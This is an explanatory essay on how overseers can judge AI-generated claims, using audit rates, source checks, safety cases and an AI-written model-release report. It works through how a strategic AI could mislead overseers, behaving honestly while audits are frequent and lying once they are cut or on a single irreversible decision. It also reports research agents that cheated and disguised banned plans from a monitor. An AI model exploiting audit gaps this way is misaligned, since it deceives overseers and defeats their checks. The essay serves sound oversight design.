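The letter depends mostly on the source's track record, and the number depends on whether the new report fits with other evidence. A trusted agent's report might get a B5 if satellite photographs contradict it, while an anonymous note might get an F1 if three independent sources confirm it. A newly installed AI model would start at F, which means only that nobody knows how good the source is and is not a worse grade than E.

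The scale does not grade the basis for a source's report. An informant who saw a document and one who heard a rumor about it could both be B sources. The analyst may consider the difference when choosing the number, but a reader who sees only "B3" can't tell what the report was based on. For an AI report, it would help to add whether anyone had opened the cited files.

Analysts also have trouble grading the source and the information separately. In a study of a US Army field exercise, Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) found that most reports received matching grades, such as B2. Some matching is natural, since reliable sources are more often right. But if analysts base the number on the letter, the number adds no information. In later research for the US Army, Samet (1975) found that the grade for the information influenced officers' estimates of whether a report was true more than the grade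 for the source did.

Someone who treats the two grades as independent may then count the same evidence twice. Suppose an analyst gives the plant's system a B because of its track record, then gives one of its flags a 2 for the same reason. If the manager takes the 2 as separate confirmation, as strong as the flag itself, she will estimate a 97% probability of a fault instead of 67%. An AI system that fills in both grades could make this mistake on every report. The plant could avoid it by having one person grade the system on its past results and another grade the new claim without seeing which system made it.

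The words on the scale are vague as well. "Usually reliable" might mean 70% to one analyst and 90% to another. Such a scale may still be the best option for human spies, because their reports are few and hard to check. But if an AI system has made thousands of checkable claims, a measured error rate would be more informative than a letter grade.

### When only one basis is available

These institutions differ most when an AI claim has good sources or a good record but not both:

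| | Sources that people can check, but no record | A good record, but no sources that people can check |
|---|---|---|
| Federal judge under draft Rule 707 | May admit the documents under the ordinary rules, but not the AI's opinion of them without proof that its method is reliable | Would usually exclude the opinion, unless the proponent can also show that the system had adequate data and worked properly in this case |
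| Auditor | Can rely on the documents after testing them | Has to test the output or the controls over it |
| Analyst using the Admiralty scale | Can pass on the report with an F and a number that reflects other evidence | Can pass on the report with an A or B and a 6 |

The analyst can be the most permissive because a grade doesn't commit anyone to act, and other reports may arrive later. An auditor who doubts a figure can collect more evidence before signing. A trial judge has to work with the evidence the parties have brought, and jurors who hear an impressive but unreliable report may not be able to disregard it.

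Courts, auditors and intelligence analysts can all use a good document without trusting the AI system that found it. If the system leads the worker's lawyer to a genuine log recording that alarm 12 stayed silent, he may not need the system's report, because he can offer the log as evidence and call the engineer who ran the test as a witness.

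## Choosing what oversight should rely on

If the engineer can testify that alarm 12 stayed silent, the court doesn't need to decide how good the AI system is. The safety manager should look for the same kind of shortcut whenever the system reports something. She can ask five questions about a claim, in this order:

1. Can she verify it outright at a reasonable cost?
2. Can she check its sources?
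3. Does the system have a record on truly comparable claims?
4. Could the system gain by misleading her?
5. Can she undo the action if the claim turns out to be false?

Asking the questions in this order saves work. If triggering the alarm takes ten minutes, she doesn't need to choose a reference class or consider the supplier's motives. Whether she can undo the action determines how sure she needs to be, although it has no bearing on whether the claim is true. For a trivial action, such as sending an engineer to look at an alarm, she can reasonably skip the other questions.

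| What the manager has | If she can undo the action | If she can't undo it |
|---|---|---|
| A direct check of the claim | Rely on the check | Have someone else repeat the check |
| Sources that largely settle the claim | Rely on the sources, opening a sample if there are too many to read | Open every source that matters, and look for missing ones |
| A record on comparable claims, from a system with nothing to gain by misleading her | Rely on the record | Rely on the record only if it rules out an error rate too high for the stakes |
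| A record on comparable claims, from a system that could gain by misleading her | Rely on the record, with random audits | Wait |
| None of these | Treat the report as a tip, and try a small step | Wait |

Waiting here means putting off the irreversible action, which is not always the same as doing nothing. If alarm 12 may not be working, carrying on as usual risks someone's death, which is irreversible, while stopping work for an afternoon costs only money. The manager should stop work and then check.

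Waiting is worthwhile only if it also produces better evidence. Suppose the system classifies all the old alarms as unreliable, and the company would scrap them in response, at a cost of $200,000. The system has a 30% chance of being wrong, and a laboratory test would reveal such a mistake 80% of the time. The test costs $10,000, including extra fire patrols in the meantime. It saves 0.3 × 0.8 × $200,000 = $48,000 on average, so the company should wait for it. If the chance of a mistake were only 5%, the test would save $8,000 on average, which is less than it costs.

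The table treats some weaknesses as disqualifying, whereas in the earlier calculations a strong record could make up for weak sources. *ADMITBench* takes the stricter approach to AI advice in industrial plants. A proposed action that fails any of five checks, covering matters such as the evidence and the physical consequences, gets no overall score, however well it does on the others. "Verify", "hold" and "escalate" count as valid answers, and a system can't gain more authority by claiming to need it. Disqualifying checks waste some information when a system is honest. They make more sense when a system can choose where to look good, because it could otherwise earn permission with whatever evidence is easiest to supply. *ADMITBench* has profiles for only two kinds of plant equipment so far and offers no evidence yet that its checks improve decisions in a working plant.

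### The case for each basis

The best argument for relying mainly on the record is that it takes less work. Once engineers have checked 1,000 logs, the manager can use the result for the next 10,000, as long as the system and the plant stay much the same. With sources, someone has to check every new claim. A record can also justify relying on a system like the imaginary AlphaPot, which gives no readable grounds for its claims. A person who insists on sources may reject an accurate forecast and accept a guess because it is well documented.

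A source check, by contrast, tests the specific claim. A system that is right 98% of the time is still sometimes wrong, and you can't tell from its record which claims are the wrong ones. A source check also remains valid when the model changes. If the supplier replaces the software on Monday, the old record describes a system the plant no longer uses, but the line in log 4417 is unchanged. If the manager blames a technician for the failure, she can show him that line, whereas he could fairly object to being blamed on the basis of a percentage.

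Checking sources is sometimes so quick that the time it takes is no reason to skip it. The plant's system flags 1,350 logs a year. If opening and reading each cited line takes a minute, checking all of them takes about 23 hours, and the manager would be foolish to rely on the system's track record instead. She still needs the track record for forecasts and for the 8,650 logs the system did not flag, because it cites nothing for those.

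### Letting the record decide how much to check

Many overseers will want to use the record to decide which sources to check. Suppose a full check, which includes reading the whole test file and calling the technician, takes an hour, and the engineers have 450 hours a year. Of the 1,350 flags, 900 concern newer alarms and are wrong 20% of the time, while 450 concern the oldest model and are wrong 60% of the time. That makes 450 false flags.

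| How the engineers choose 450 flags to check | False flags found |
|---|---|
| At random from all the flags | 150 |
| Only flags about the oldest model | 270 |
| 90 about newer alarms and 360 about the oldest model | 234 |

Using the system's track record helps if its errors are accidental. But a strategic system could earn lighter checks by behaving well and then mislead the manager where she has stopped looking. If the engineers check only the oldest alarm model, they will not catch a false report about a newer one. Dividing the checks among all the models finds 36 fewer false flags than concentrating on the oldest, but every kind of claim gets some checks.

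### How often to audit

Game theorists study this problem with inspection games, in which an inspector decides how often to check someone who may be breaking a rule. They also use these games to model arms control and tax audits. Suppose the manager checks 10% of claims at random, and a check always exposes a false one. If the system makes only one false claim, she will miss it 90% of the time. If it makes twenty, she has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of catching at least one.

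To deter lying, she also has to make detection costly. Let q be the share of claims she checks, G the system's gain from a false claim that escapes, and L its loss when she catches one. Compared with honesty, a false claim gains on average

(1 − q)G − qL.

This is negative, so that honesty is better, when

L/G > (1 − q)/q.

At an audit rate of 10%, a system that made only false claims would get away with nine on average before the auditor caught one. The loss from being caught must therefore be more than nine times the gain from each false claim that goes uncaught.

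| Share of claims checked | One false claim escapes | Twenty all escape | Loss needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 82% | More than 99 times the gain |
| 5% | 95% | 36% | More than 19 times |
| 10% | 90% | 12% | More than 9 times |
| 25% | 75% | 0.3% | More than 3 times |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0001% | More than the gain itself |

Checking the cited sources won't expose every misleading omission. If a check exposes only one in ten, auditing 10% of claims catches 1% of such omissions, and deterring them requires a loss from being caught that is more than 99 times the gain from going undetected. The manager would do better to improve the check, for example by comparing the cited logs with the test schedule, than to make the penalty harsher.

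This arithmetic matters even if the system doesn't reason about penalties. Suppose a developer trains it with a score of +1 for each false claim that goes undetected, −5 for each one caught, and 0 for an honest claim. If 10% of claims are audited, false claims score 0.4 on average, so training would tend to encourage them.

The manager also has to commit to her audits. Suppose a check costs her $20 and an undetected false claim costs $2,000. If she decides case by case, she will check only when she thinks at least 1% of claims are false. A strategic system can then lie about 1% of the time. Doubling the penalty would roughly halve the number of checks she needs, but the system would still lie at about the same rate. She does better to announce an audit rate slightly above the minimum that deters lying and keep to it. That means continuing to pay for checks that find nothing, even though somebody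 will propose cutting them.

Suppose she does cut the audits, halving the rate after every clean quarter, from 40% to 20%, 10% and then 5%. If the system loses 15 times as much from a caught lie as it gains from an undetected one, honesty is better for it only while the rate is above 6.25%. It is therefore truthful for three quarters and starts lying in the fourth, when the rate falls to 5%. Its record was perfect until then because of the audits she has since cut.

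A good record can therefore justify fewer checks for accidental mistakes, but the minimum rate of checking should depend on what the system could gain. If the loss is fixed at 9, overseers should check more than 10% of claims when the gain is 1, more than half when it is 9, and more than 90% when it is 81.

### One decision that nobody can undo

Random audits work over a long series of claims, so they are poorly suited to a single irreversible decision. If the manager leaves the decisive claim to a 10% audit, it has a 90% chance of going unchecked. Finding the mistake a month later would help her judge the next claim but would not reverse the action.

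Deterrence also fails. If a lie would gain the system a thousand times as much as a routine lie, its loss if caught would have to exceed nine thousand routine gains, and she may have nothing that large to take away. If the system has nothing to lose, a false claim is worth trying at any audit rate below 100%. The 20 clean checks in the earlier example would not help against a system that saves its only lie for this occasion, and she can't raise the approval bar above 100%. She has to check every claim the decision depends on, or replace the decision with smaller steps she can reverse.

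### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Engineers who measure the system's track record should read each log before they see the system's answer, and an overseer can take the same precaution when making decisions. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied a procedure in which a person and an AI system judge each case independently. Their answer stands if they agree, and otherwise a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

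The researchers compared this with the usual arrangement, in which the person sees the AI's advice before deciding. They used ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on matters such as skin cancer and deepfakes. Independent judgment was more accurate in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The researchers reconstructed the pairs from earlier experiments, and the people they paired had never worked together, so the results don't show how a team would behave when its members know the procedure.

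The improvement came from cases where the AI was right. When people disagreed with correct advice, they adopted it only 34% of the time, but tie-breakers independently reached the AI's answer 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, independent judgment was about 12 points less accurate than the usual arrangement. People who first answered correctly rejected wrong advice 80% of the time, while tie-breakers chose the correct answer only 47% of the time. People and AI systems evidently find some of the same cases difficult, so working separately does not make their errors fully independent.

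The AI was right 77% of the time across the datasets, so the gains outweighed the losses. By the study's figures, the two would cancel out if the AI were right about 53% of the time. The method therefore works well for combining a human with a system that has a decent record, but it protects poorly against a system that chooses its errors. It also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. If a decision can't be undone, any disagreement should stop the action without a tie-break.

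### Tests that the system never sees

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes a way to judge AI research without relying on the AI's account of it. In this work from Anthropic's fellowship program, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in smaller models, including deception and telling users what they want to hear.

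For each kind, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks without seeing the test questions. A separate evaluator also scored the trained models on a hidden benchmark, whose data the operating system blocked the agents from accessing. In all ten cases, the method that scored highest on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one.

The arrangement also covers provenance. Each agent had to describe its method before any results existed, and the system froze the description so the agent couldn't change it afterwards. One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another compared the code with the description. An agent that edited its code needed approval again. Overseers can use the hidden score if they can't follow a method, and can rerun the code if they doubt the score.

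A later scan flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, for cheating. In 26, the agent had rerun the same method hoping for a lucky score. Eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer, such as disguising a banned plan. None of the 39 was among the methods that the study reported as its best. However, the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. The monitor ran on the same model as the agents, so it may have missed what they would miss. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

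A hidden test also becomes less reliable when people use it to choose a winner. If 150 equally good methods were scored on a test whose results varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score would typically be about 8 points above the average. Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmark to select some methods for further testing, so they judged those methods on simulated conversations that had played no part in the selection. This approach depends on having something to measure, so it helps much less with the hard-to-judge research that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

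### Safety cases

When no single test can answer a question, a company can at least write down how its combined evidence is meant to support an answer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organized, defensible argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold.

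OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. In November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from training to release. A Japanese news report on that document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), says a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. The review covers the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short.

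A safety case makes gaps in the evidence easier to see, because a reader can point to an argument and ask which evidence supports it, but it doesn't make weak evidence stronger. Its statement of scope should also include the reference class. If a company tested a model only in English conversations, the safety case should not cover agents that run programs overnight.

### A report that a new model is safe to release

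Suppose a company asks its current model to assess the next one. The current model reads the test results and activity logs, then writes a 200-page report concluding that the new model is safe to release. This scenario is plausible. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an unfinished version of the somewhat more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released version.

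"Safe to release" is too broad to verify outright, so the company's board should divide the report into claims that different evidence can support:

| Claim in the report | What should carry the weight |
|---|---|
| The model failed 58 of 60 tasks in a test of dangerous skills | Verification, by outsiders who rerun the test |
| It never tried to get around a restriction during a month of staff use | Sources, namely complete logs that neither model could edit |
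| The filters block 99.5% of attempts at misuse | A record, measured by outsiders on fresh attempts |
| It will behave as well after release as it did in tests | Neither, because this model has no record outside the company |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | A decision by people who are accountable for it |

Suppose the report relies on 400 test results. Assessors who rerun 40 at random would miss a single false result 90% of the time. If the conclusion depends mainly on 12 of the results, they should rerun all 12 and sample the rest. They should also compare the report with the original test plan. If the plan lists 43 tests and the report covers 40, they should assume the missing three went badly until someone produces the results.

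A report could accurately say "no significant decline" about each of ten results and still give the board the wrong impression, because small declines may be significant together. In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, the reported methods passed a check for damage to the models' general abilities, but instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases. Each drop was small enough to be due to chance. If rises and falls were equally likely and the cases were independent, all ten scores would fall about once in a thousand times. Some cases used the same original model, so they were not fully independent.

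Suppose the author, the current model, has written 300 summaries of test results with no known errors. Those summaries are comparable to the first claim in the table, but not to a prediction about how a new model will behave among millions of users. The board has no long series of releases with known outcomes to use instead.

The board should also assume that the report's author could gain by misleading it. The company wants to sell the new model, and the people who trained the current one may have rewarded reports that let work continue. The two models may share flaws because they learned from similar data. The report may still be honest, but the board doesn't have enough evidence to rule out dishonesty.

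Outside assessors can reduce this problem if they have enough access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, argues that they need access much like an employee's to internal systems, staff and documents. It recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces a trial in November 2026 in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will examine the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models. In the imaginary case, the assessors should write down their own view of the main evidence before they read the AI's report.

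Governments cannot yet count on independent assessment. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps in the country's arrangements. It also says that the government must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. Under present law, a company's board can decide whether to release a model, but neither the board nor an AI-written report can settle which risks the public should accept.

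The board's decision should depend on the kind of release. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, it can't take them back. Publication should wait because the report has not established how the model will behave outside the company. If the company keeps the model on its own computers, it can start with 1,000 vetted users, watch for problems and withdraw access. It should write down beforehand what would make it stop.

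A limited release would create the record that the report lacked. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI similarly gives staff access to a model and observes how it behaves in real work before deciding whether to release it publicly. During a limited release, the model might still behave better than it would with more users, so a good month would justify admitting more users but not publishing the weights. Even the limited release depends on what the assessors find. If the company can't explain the three missing tests, it should hold the model back, even if every reported result is correct.
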